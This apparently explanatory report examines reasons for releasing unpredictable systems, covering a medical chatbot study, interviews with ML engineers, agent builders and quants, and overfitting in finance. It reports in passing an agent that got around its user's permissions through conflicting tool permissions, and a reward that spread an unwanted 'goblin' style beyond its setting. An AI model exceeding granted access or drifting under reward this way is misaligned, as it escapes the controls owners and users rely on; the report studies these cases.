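# Reasons practitioners give for releasing systems whose behaviour they cannot predict

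## What "cannot predict" means, and how to judge a reason for release

Engineers, traders and AI companies often release systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and many say so openly. These systems include chatbots, trading programs, large pieces of conventional software and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The people responsible usually give reasons for the release, and how good those reasons are depends partly on what "cannot predict" means in each case.

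A team that wants to offer the public a chatbot for medical advice may have a language model that passes licensing-exam questions and names the right illness in nearly every written case they try, but still not know what will happen when a worried person with a headache starts typing. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers also recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to treat a scenario as their own. Those who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge.

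In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out part of the information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and people often failed to pick it out. Tests with exam questions and simulated patients (other language models playing the part) did not predict these failures. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well question patients better. But the failures arose in conversations between people and models, so testing a newer model alone would not show whether they had been fixed.

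### Four meanings of "we cannot predict it"

Sometimes the speaker means that nobody can explain why the system produced a particular output. Two participants in the medical study sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Engineers could recompute every step that led to each answer and still be unable to explain why the answers differed.

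Or the developer may not know the failure rate. A company may know that its customer-service bot sometimes invents a refund policy, but not whether it does so once in a hundred conversations or once in a million. A test score may not help much in estimating the rate. In several of Bean and colleagues' comparisons, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls this mismatch between tests and real use the "evaluation gap".

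It is harder to admit that the makers cannot even list the kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often. It is hard to imagine a tester thinking to check for that before the launch.

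Finally, a system may behave as expected on its own but in ways nobody expected when it interacts with others. The medical chatbots did this with people. A trading program can do it with other programs, because its makers tested it on past prices, which never reacted to its orders, while competing programs in a live market will react.

The inability to explain an output is usually called opacity. A system is unpredictable when its makers cannot say in advance how often, or in what ways, it will go wrong in use. This definition covers the other three admissions. Opacity and unpredictability often occur together, but either can occur without the other. OpenAI eventually explained its goblins in some detail, but months too late to have predicted them. And a post office can know quite well how often a thoroughly opaque machine misreads handwritten postcodes, because new envelopes resemble past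 ones.

### Why learned systems differ from written programs

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules, and when something goes wrong an engineer can usually find the faulty line and change it. Developers of a learned system instead write a training procedure and choose the data and a way of scoring outputs. The procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the scores improve. Nobody wrote down whatever rules the trained system follows, so developers cannot read them before release.

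The goblin case shows how this can weaken a developer's control. OpenAI had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality and rewarded answers that suited it. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. A written rule for the Nerdy setting would normally have applied only there, but the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the setting. According to OpenAI, training can carry a rewarded style beyond the setting that earned the reward, and some of the model's own answers were then used as examples in later training. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction against goblins to its coding product.

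Large written programs, like learned systems, can be unpredictable. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, warns that some defects in ordinary software appear only once real traffic arrives, because test environments differ from the live one and tests cover only some of the possible situations. Once a fault appears, though, the engineers can usually find its cause in the code, which the makers of learned systems often cannot do.

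### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out an early account of the problem for large language models. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, started from a regularity called a scaling law. A model's loss, which is its average error at predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and model size in the right proportions. The curve is close to a power law,

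L ≈ a · C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that developers fit to earlier training runs. Every tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the loss by about the same fraction. A company can work out what a given improvement will cost before it spends the money.

Particular abilities improved without such warning. Models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. A single ability can improve quickly while overall performance changes slowly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

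They also argued that a finished model may have an ability that nobody notices until someone asks for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players found inputs that made it talk about anything. In an experiment, the researchers asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a use the researchers opposed. The largest model reached 63% accuracy, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial tool for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarms were skewed more heavily against Black defendants than those of COMPAS. In its plain-language summary of the paper, Anthropic conceded that developers "can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge" when they scale up models.

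However, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the choice of score, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. For example, suppose the answer to an addition problem has three digits, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. The score is then p³, so values of p of 20%, 43% and 93% produce scores of about 1%, 8% and 80%. Someone who had thought to track addition digit by digit would have seen the ability improving before the score jumped.

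Changing the score does not make performance on every task predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On other tasks, performance got worse with scale, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Results on one test of common-sense questions looked erratic in one research team's set-up and orderly in another's. The data came from only two earlier projects, and the researchers acknowledged that better methods might solve the problem.

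Six months later, the same three researchers and two colleagues had a better method. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast other models' scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula. Forecasting has clearly improved for tasks that already have a name and a score, but the training that follows a model's initial run still makes those scores harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this later training left models built with similar computing power performing very differently. Forecasting has progressed much less for failures that nobody has thought to name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists new capabilities that "sometimes emerge unpredictably" among the technical obstacles to managing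 risk.

### Deployment, release and what surrounds them

Deployment means putting a system to real work, whether inside the company or for outside users. Release is narrower and means making the system available to people outside the company that built it. A fund that trades with its own model deploys it without releasing it. Laws may define these terms differently. California's SB 53 (2025), a statute on frontier models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which this report calls release, and has separate provisions for a developer's internal use.

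In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Google calls the trial stage canarying. In its example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The trial limits failures in this way only if somebody notices the fault before access widens, and a trial at a quiet hour will probably miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

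Rollback means withdrawing a new version and restoring the previous one. Companies do this routinely for services that run on their own machines, but it is impossible for an open-weight model because anyone can download the trained numbers and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A postmortem is a written account of what happened in a failure and why. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says it should also record the incident's impact, what staff did to limit the damage, and what they will do to stop it happening again.

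### Eight reasons for going ahead

This report sorts the reasons practitioners give into eight groups of its own. People often give several of these reasons at once.

- Learning from use: some faults come to light only when the system is doing real work.
- Good results: a strong record justifies using a system even if nobody can explain it.
- Limited damage: thanks to the safeguards around the system, failures will be small, noticeable and reversible.
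- Cost of delay: waiting withholds benefits and so does harm of its own.
- Competition: a less careful rival will release a similar system anyway.
- Accepted unknowns: we already rely on drugs, human minds and other things that we do not fully understand.
- Time to adapt: gradual exposure lets society prepare for stronger systems.
- Responsibility elsewhere: users, customers, suppliers or regulators are the ones who must judge the risk.

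### Four questions to put to any of them

A reason can be sincere, and even true, without supporting the release. Four questions help test whether it does. They draw on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who treats introducing a technology with little operating experience behind it as an experiment on society. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) adapts the demands of three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into sixteen conditions for such experiments. Suppose the medical chatbot team says it must release the product to learn how patients will use it.

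The factual premise is largely true, judging by the medical study, in which neither exam questions nor simulated patients revealed the failure that appeared with real people.

Does the premise justify a release of this size, or only a smaller one? The need to watch real people use the chatbot is a good reason to let some people use it, but launching it to millions needs a further argument. Van de Poel's conditions include containing the risks as far as is reasonable and scaling up deliberately, so that early mistakes are small and people can learn from them.

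One way to judge a reason for release is to ask who would bear the harm and whether they agreed to it. Medical research relies on each subject's informed consent, but van de Poel explains why this works badly for technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new product will affect, and requiring consent from each of them would let any one person block it, however much it benefited the rest. Where the risks are unknown, people also lack the information they would need in order to consent. He asks instead that people know about the experiment, that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and that those exposed can influence it and withdraw. He also asks for protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for harm that cannot be undone. A chatbot's user can withdraw by closing the window, but that does little for the victim of a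 fraud that someone else committed with the chatbot's help.

In this case, the team could very likely get the same benefit with less exposure. Bean and colleagues found the failure using recruited participants and invented illnesses, so no sick person depended on the answers. Van de Poel's first condition is that there are no other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits.

### What each kind of evidence can show

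Interviews and surveys record what engineers believe and how they describe their work, which may differ from what they do. Public statements show what a company was willing to say at the time. A theoretical argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to check the premises. Measurements come closest to testing a premise directly, but they cover only the systems and uses that the researchers tried, and very rare failures pose a separate statistical problem. Written rules show what an authority requires, not whether the requirement reduces harm.

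A stated reason need not be the motive. Ganguli and colleagues, writing from inside a company that builds such models, named money, scientific research and prestige as motives for developing and deploying them. None of these is among the eight reasons above. This does not refute any of the eight, because a company that wants the revenue may also be right that delay does harm. But the premise behind a reason needs checking from outside, whoever gives it.

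Failure reports have a different weakness, because people write them only after failures. Google reports that in its experience new software or configuration changes trigger most incidents, but that share doesn't measure how dangerous releases are. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 100 incidents, 60 of which each follow from a different change. Changes then account for 60% of the incidents, but only 0.6% of changes caused one, and the other 9,940 changes led to no postmortem.

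## What machine-learning engineers and agent builders say in interviews and surveys

Machine-learning engineers seldom have to defend a release in general terms, but when researchers ask how they work, many describe a routine that applies the "limited damage" reason. They expect not to know how a model behaves until people are using it, so they release it gradually, watch it, patch it and keep an older system ready in case it fails.

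*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. The researchers interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in production, meaning live use. The models' tasks included steering self-driving cars, choosing advertisements and suggesting replies to customers. The researchers recruited during the 2021–22 academic year, starting with the professional networks of the team's faculty members. The first round leaned towards large companies and the western United States, so they then advertised on Discord, Slack and Twitter and sought out people at smaller firms.

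The researchers held semi-structured interviews in video calls of 45 to 75 minutes, asking open questions about a prepared list of topics. They labelled passages of the transcripts with codes such as "A/B testing", then merged and grouped the codes into five themes. The main themes were clear by the sixteenth interview, and the last two interviews confirmed them.

The study's title doesn't exactly match anything a participant said. An engineer at a large cloud-computing company, identified as Lg3, said that until a model is in live use, the engineers have no "good idea of how the model is going to behave" there. In an earlier version of the study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the same engineer says that early in a rollout the team lacks a "good sample" of that behaviour. This is a narrower complaint than having no idea, because the team knows something about the model but its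 early trials cover too little of what real customers will do.

Some of the surprises have mundane causes. Four engineers described data leakage, in which a model learns from information it won't have in live use. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults might train on a field that bank staff fill in only after a default. It would do very well in tests and badly with new applicants. The engineers typically discovered such errors after the released model had made several wrong predictions.

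### What they do instead of predicting

Ten of the 18 described staged rollouts. At Lg3's company, a new version goes to test machines, then through two intermediate groups of machines, and only then to all customers. Some teams first run a "shadow" stage, in which the new model makes predictions on live data but no user sees them. This doesn't work for recommender systems, because people can't click on recommendations they never see.

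One engineer at a financial technology company described releasing a chatbot that suggested replies for customer support. The team very slowly increased the share of traffic it handled. When a colleague noticed an odd suggestion, the engineers considered writing a rule to block others like it. They knew, for instance, that the model might make up a shop's opening hours, so a filter threw out any reply that mentioned a time. They could write that filter without knowing how often or why the model would invent opening hours.

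Five engineers kept an older or simpler model in reserve. Six described on-call shifts, in which one engineer handles problems for a week or two and then writes up the incidents. Lg3's team also kept some decisions away from its model, which allocated computing resources among customers. At the start of the Covid pandemic, the team used fixed rules to reserve resources for hospitals. This is probably the most convincing safeguard in the study, because it protected the customers for whom a mistake would have been worst.

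Many teams used a product metric, such as the share of people who click or subscribe, to decide whether to widen a release. One engineer's company releases a change fully if it produces a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. Such a test can detect a model that annoys customers, but a model that misled people into subscribing would pass, and the test doesn't measure harm to people who are not customers.

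Rollouts stop a lot of changes. A manager in advertising estimated that 40% to 50% of ideas reached an initial launch and that the company then dropped about half of those, leaving 20% to 25%. Trying one idea took more than three months. But the company dropped some launches over legal or privacy problems, so we can't tell from the estimate how many faulty models the rollout caught.

Engineers tolerate more unpredictability when a failure would do less harm. One interviewee at a small company that extracts text from documents said that "bugs will go to production" and that this was acceptable if they were not too catastrophic. People working on self-driving cars were warier. At one large company, engineers had stopped relying on average scores alone and tested each model on chosen scenarios involving pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts.

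An engineer at a medium-sized self-driving company told Shankar and colleagues that stricter evaluation had slowed releases but was worth it: "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad." One engineer's view doesn't establish what the industry does, but this preference makes sense for self-driving cars, because rolling back a model can't undo their worst failures.

### Where the safeguards leak

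Damage stays limited only if somebody notices a fault soon and can correct it. The engineers themselves gave plenty of evidence that this doesn't always happen.

An engineer at a small finance company said that feedback on live predictions arrived at least two weeks late, and sometimes never. With a two-week delay, a model that made 10,000 decisions a day and got an extra 1% of them wrong after an update would make 1,400 additional bad decisions before anyone had the data to see them. A staged rollout that began with 5% of customers would cut this to 70, but only if the team waited more than two weeks before widening access. Five other interviewees also reported delayed feedback, and one of their companies had spent two to three years building a system for people to label live data by hand.

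Automatic alerts are supposed to fill the gap. One engineer who worked on recommender systems said that you typically ignore most of them and that 90% "aren't immediate". In years of work, only one had required getting up in the middle of the night. Ignoring most alerts may be sensible, because false alarms are hard to avoid when a team monitors many things at once. If a team runs 100 independent checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one on a day when nothing is wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But frequent harmless alerts also make it easier to dismiss a serious one. The advertising manager's company was building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. If engineers had wrongly ignored a certain kind of alert, the model would learn to hide it.

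Other faults trigger no alert. A manager at a self-driving company recalled that someone had swapped two variables in the training code. Accuracy in training still looked high, and in live use it would have fallen only slightly. A colleague happened to spot the mistake while reading the code, and the manager couldn't think of any other way they would have found it.

Correcting a fault can also create a lasting problem. One model kept misidentifying the Egyptian president because people spell his name in many ways. Retraining it would have meant relabelling the data, so the engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Rules like this pile up, and engineers can end up unable to predict how the safeguards themselves will behave. The recommender engineer said that even after a model improved, removing the old filters was too risky, because they were part of the live system and taking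 them out might cause failures elsewhere.

Engineers sometimes explain a model's success after the fact. The self-driving manager said that people try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation for why it works". The finance engineer offered conjectures to customers who demanded reasons for particular predictions. Shankar and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this, since even a false explanation may satisfy customers and help a team plan its next experiments. I would worry more about the customers, because someone who mistakes a guess for an explanation will misjudge the risk; some traders refuse to use opaque models at all.

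The study has limits as evidence about release. The researchers did not probe the engineers about risk or fairness, and they did not interview others involved, such as product managers. Every engineer interviewed had a model in live use, so a team that had judged its only model too risky to release could not have taken part. The eighteen interviews can show that a safeguard fails in a particular way, but they cannot establish how often it does.

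### How agent builders limit the damage

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. Its errors can therefore become actions, such as changing a file or sending a message. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, 14 in full use and six in pilots, between April and November 2025. In the same period they ran a survey, circulated through a summit, a meetup, an online course and social media, which received 306 valid responses. Their main survey analysis covers the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

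Of 66 respondents asked why they had built an agent, 80% chose higher productivity, 72% chose fewer hours of human work, and only 12% chose reducing risk. Pan and colleagues point out that a team can measure time saved fairly easily but needs much longer to confirm a reduction in risk. Higher productivity is a reason to want an agent, but it doesn't show that releasing it is safe.

The builders kept their agents under tight control. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent ran for at most about ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, people had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It has some freedom within each task but cannot choose different tasks. Only one team let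 its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment.

Formal testing was much less common. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on expert opinion, user feedback and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Some had little choice, because their field had no public data or each client wanted a different product. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that even when evaluations have measured how an agent behaves under test, an organisation still has to decide whether that is enough evidence to deploy it.

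When Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank their difficulties, 38% of 29 put "core technical performance" first, more than chose any other category. The category includes reliability, but also speed and the ability to serve more users. The researchers noticed a paradox, because if reliability is the biggest problem, it is unclear how these agents reach production.

Builders say they put agents where mistakes can do little harm. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, but a human engineer has to carry it out. Three teams used sandboxes, and one team limited its agent to a restricted set of commands that hid the live system. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who could more easily spot and correct errors.

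Read-only access supports the "limited damage" argument better than a staged rollout alone, which only limits how many people encounter a fault. It restricts what a fault can do to the system, even if nobody foresaw the fault. But a read-only agent can still leak data, and about 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, and found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor guide to danger, since deleting a database may take only one step.

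Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, but the study did not measure how many errors those people caught. If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches four errors in five, 1% of cases still go wrong. Some teams had a second model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and had people check a random sample of the confident ones. The random checks can reveal errors that neither model flagged. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

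*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a case in which users noticed a failure before the builders did. The team's system used a lead agent to assign searches to several others. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, but the team could not tell whether the agents were writing poor queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. It found the causes only after it began recording what the agents did in live use. This supports the claim that some faults appear only in use, but it also means that a team needs a way to record what its system does before it can count on learning from a release.

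The limits on autonomy that Pan and colleagues found date from 2025, and models have improved considerably since. Whether the limits should loosen depends on why builders adopted them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to models that were not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If so, better models should be given more freedom. Pan and colleagues think human oversight may remain as a deliberate choice, partly because most tasks lack a quick automatic check. Programming is an exception because a computer can run and test the code, so coding agents might gain freedom sooner than agents that handle insurance work. Advice to organisations was still cautious in August 2026, when *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommended deciding in advance which of an agent's decisions need human review and warned that even well-tested agents fail in conditions nobody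 anticipated.

These percentages are rough. The sample was not random. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Even with random samples of the same sizes, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way for the 68%, which is based on 60 people's answers to the question about steps, and about 18 for the 38% who ranked technical performance first. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

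A more serious problem is that the main analysis covers only agents that had reached users. Without data on abandoned agents, it cannot show whether limiting an agent to ten steps helps it succeed. If 68% of abandoned agents had the same limit, the limit would not explain why the others survived.

### "The final responsibility lies at the client's side"

Many of these agents run on another company's model and serve a client that a third company employs to deal with the public, so it is easy to believe that judging the risk is someone else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022) explored that belief in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, for which they interviewed 27 people who worked on AI. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. The group included employees of eight companies,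 four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Participants were spread over four continents, and all but one were men.

One engineer had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with bias in the translations, because any engineer who used his work would know about it. He said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another participant, who worked further from any finished product, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He did not know how he could prevent the harm if a buyer used the equipment to make gun barrels, "because I didn't make the gun".

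To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating a fact about how the work was organised rather than making excuses. Software engineers have good technical reasons to divide large systems into modules, which let each team work on its own part without understanding all the others. But a harm may come from the way the modules combine, and then no team is responsible for it. The participants could recognise harms, but usually thought that dealing with them was someone else's job.

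Other developers share this belief. The respondents in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) were committed to preventing harm but still left the main responsibility with their users.

The premise is partly true, since the people closest to a product's final use often know most about it. A hospital knows its patients better than the maker of a general-purpose model does, but it may know very little about the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of several suppliers' work and appear only once the system is in use. Individual users are often in a worse position. The people in Bean and colleagues' medical study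 did not know which symptoms they needed to tell the chatbot about, and making them responsible for the outcome would not have given them that knowledge.

Suppliers also have more control than some of them think. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection tool into one for identifying people. A determined user could still have done it, but with more work. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after a customer used its software in a way that the press widely reported as unethical. Widder and Nafus suggest that engineers ask what their product makes easier or harder, instead of whether they have full control.

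A wider release can reduce this control. One participant knew all of his product's clients and was confident that none was doing harm with it. He expected to lose track of what clients did once the product was public and had perhaps 10,000 of them. After such a release, a company cannot cite its careful choice of customers as a safeguard, because it no longer chooses them.

The interviews provide less evidence about who decides on a release. Many of the participants Widder and Nafus interviewed about responsible AI guidelines had no authority over such decisions. One learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but regretted having no part in it. Shankar's and Pan's teams also concentrated on engineers and their methods, and none of the three studies was designed to examine how the leaders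 of an AI company decide to release a frontier model.

Passing on responsibility is reasonable when the recipient knows about the risk, can act on it and has agreed to take it on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the regulated organisation using a system keep the main responsibility, and that suppliers take a share based on what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard the translation engineer keeps some responsibility, because he chose the components, could have tested the translations for bias and had no evidence that the next engineer would test them.

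## What traders and quantitative analysts say about models they cannot explain

In interviews, many traders and quantitative analysts ("quants", who build mathematical models for finance) are reluctant to accept past profits as a reason to keep using a model they cannot explain. Profit is a very direct version of the "good results" reason, because a firm can measure how much money a model made even when it doesn't know why the model bought a particular share.

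*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from late 2017 to late 2020 with people at hedge funds, trading firms, banks, exchanges, technology suppliers and regulators. Of these, 45 had applied machine learning to investing, trading or managing risk. Hansen and Borch argue that a model can reduce a firm's uncertainty about the market while adding uncertainty about the model itself, because nobody can explain how it reaches its predictions. This "critical model uncertainty", as they call it, matters most when a firm has to guess what its model will do next.

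One case is a clearing bank, which settles trades and lends clients money to make them. The bank already used a statistical model to estimate how much a client's holdings might lose by the next day. The head of the risk team worried that this model would miss a fault in a client's own trading program. The team built a neural network that looked for trading unlike the rest of the data, without anyone defining a fault in advance. If a client that normally made one trade a second suddenly made 10,000, the bank would phone to ask whether everything was all right. The bank now knew more about its clients, but it relied on a kind of model whose workings even specialists struggle to explain.

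An opaque model is easy to defend in this case. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call, and a missed problem leaves the bank roughly where it was before it had the model, unless the staff have stopped looking for trouble themselves.

Opacity is a weaker excuse for skipping tests. At a London conference in 2018, a risk analyst from a Dutch clearing bank presented a similar model, and someone asked why the team had run so few tests on it. *The virtue of simplicity* (Hansen, 2020) quotes the analyst's reply, "because it works. And I have deadlines too!" But the team needed the tests to find out whether it worked. A model that looks for faults produces no count of the faults it missed, so its performance is harder to judge than that of a trading model, which produces a profit or a loss.

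### The best model they had ever built

Hansen and Borch interviewed a quant, K031, who designed trading models at a large hedge fund in the UK. The team had a model that was "doing fantastically well" and had performed well in ten years of backtests (trials on past market data). Senior management refused to trade with it because the developers could not explain where its predictions came from. K031 called this a shame in some sense, since the model "was the best we had ever done", but accepted that a fund can't trade a model without being able to explain where the money comes from.

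Hansen and Borch mention that Man Group and BlackRock, two very large asset managers, each shelved models they found too opaque to explain. Most of the traders and portfolio managers in the study were uneasy about models they could not follow, except those at a few firms wholly committed to complex machine learning.

K039, a quant at an American hedge fund, shared this unease despite having the mathematics to build such models. K039 remembered pricing financial products so complicated that it was hard to tell what they would do in a given market. The quant said a model was very risky if you were not comfortable with how it would behave under stress. K039 said that in a neural network with ten or more layers "you cannot keep track", but expected linear regression, which adds up the weighted effects of a few inputs, to be around forever because people find it intuitive.

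A former portfolio manager who now sold analytical tools said that asset managers in particular would need to understand how a model reached its answer. But he also wanted models complex enough that competitors could not easily copy them.

K031's managers may have given up a lot of money. Still, knowing where profits come from is useful once they stop. Suppose a model loses 5% in a month. If the fund knows the model made money because other investors reacted slowly to company earnings, it can check whether those investors now react faster. A fund that knows only that the model used to work has to guess whether it is broken or unlucky. Hansen and Borch found that people were put off unexplained models in large part because they feared not knowing what was happening if one began to go wrong.

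### What ten good years are worth

How much evidence ten years of good backtests provides depends on how many models the team had tried, which K031 did not mention.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 worthless strategies, each as likely to make money in any year as to lose it. The chance that a given strategy makes money in all ten years is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The team should expect about one perfect record, and there is a 62% chance of at least one. About 11 strategies will make money in nine or more years. If a typical strategy's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of zero, the best of the thousand will show an average gain of about 10% a year, though its expected gain in the eleventh year, like that of all the others, is zero. These figures assume that the strategies are independent. Variations on a single idea would produce fewer lucky winners.

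Picking a model that did well by luck is one way to overfit, which means mistaking noise in past data for a pattern that will continue. A single model can also overfit by fitting its training data too closely. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning practitioners in Hansen and Borch's study raised overfitting as a problem. The usual check is to test the finished model on data kept back from training. A model that does very well on the training data and badly on the rest has almost certainly overfitted.

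The check gets weaker each time a team uses it. If the team tries its 11 lucky strategies on two more years of data it had kept back, each has a one-in-four chance of making money in both years, so about three will pass. The team might then truthfully announce that three strategies had succeeded on data that wasn't used to develop them, even though all three are worthless.

This problem is especially bad in finance because the field has so little useful data. For *The end of theory?* (2026), Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed 22 people in investment, banking, credit and financial analysis. One said that finance often relies on only a few hundred relevant observations, which can lead people to overestimate what their statistics can establish. A senior director at a British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that there is something real behind facial recognition data, but a lot of "spurious stuff"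 behind market data, and that this stuff changes quickly. A software developer formerly at a high-frequency trading firm in Chicago recalled that the firm hired people to recreate machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere. The developer said the recreated strategies seldom worked and compared the results to tossing a coin.

K031's managers could have had a good reason to distrust the model even if they didn't care about explanations. The team described it as its best ever, and the best of many attempts is the one whose record is most likely to overstate how good it is. If the team had tried only a handful of models, the ten-year record would be much stronger evidence.

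Trading with a small sum of money would provide cleaner evidence, because no one can fit a model to prices that don't exist yet. It may take a long time, however. Let S be the model's average yearly gain divided by the standard deviation of its yearly gains. To distinguish that average from zero by the usual standard of about two standard errors, the fund needs roughly

n = (2/S)²

years of trading. With S = 0.5, a fund that holds its investments for months would need 16 years. A firm that makes thousands of small and largely independent trades a day might reach S = 5, and would then need about two months. This difference may explain part of the disagreement in the interviews. A very fast trader can learn from live results before much has changed, while an ordinary fund may have to decide on the basis of backtests and whatever understanding it has.

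### When the conditions change

Even when a model's track record owes nothing to luck, it only shows how the model performed under the conditions of that period. A practitioner writing in Advisor Perspectives (2025) recalls that quants in the 1970s built small computers to beat roulette. Some worked from the physics of the ball and wheel, while others used primitive machine learning to exploit patterns in the results, whether or not they knew the cause.

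A roulette wheel with 37 slots might have a fault that makes the ball land on 17 once in 30 spins on average. A winning bet returns 36 times the stake, so a gambler who always bets on 17 will gain an average of 36/30 − 1, or 20%, per bet. The gambler can establish this by counting spins, without knowing what is wrong with the wheel. But if the casino repairs it overnight, the same bet will lose an average of 2.7% (36/37 − 1). A gambler who knew that the fault was a loose piece of metal could look for it before betting, while one who had only counted spins would have to find out about the repair by losing money.

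Lasting shifts in how a market behaves, known as "regime changes", are fairly common. In *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, In Young Cho, who helps lead the trading firm's machine-learning research, discusses working with frequent regime changes, little data and a lot of noise. Some of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees worried that models would not adapt fast enough to a political upheaval or a change in central-bank policy. Models can also drift away from reality in ordinary times. Firms run statistical tests to detect this, but one interviewee said that drift can happen very quickly and that it is often hard to intervene early enough.

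A model's success can also change market conditions, because the more money a firm trades with it, the more its orders move prices and trigger other firms' programs. Backtests leave out these reactions, which mattered a great deal in the crash of May 2010.

Some dangers may not appear in the record. For example, a strategy might gain 1% in a normal month and lose everything in one month out of 80, on average. It would lose money on average, because 0.9875 × 1% is less than 0.0125 × 100%, yet it would have a 22% chance of getting through ten years without a bad month. If the fund understood that the strategy was in effect selling insurance against a crash, it would know to ask what happens in a crash. K039 wanted to be able to answer this kind of question before trading.

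A good record can justify using an opaque model if the firm has counted its failed attempts, has many live results, can quickly detect a change in market conditions, and can afford its losses until it detects one. A fast trading firm with strict position limits might meet all four requirements. A pension fund with a ten-year backtest probably does not, and its savers would bear the losses.

### Simple models and the firms that go without

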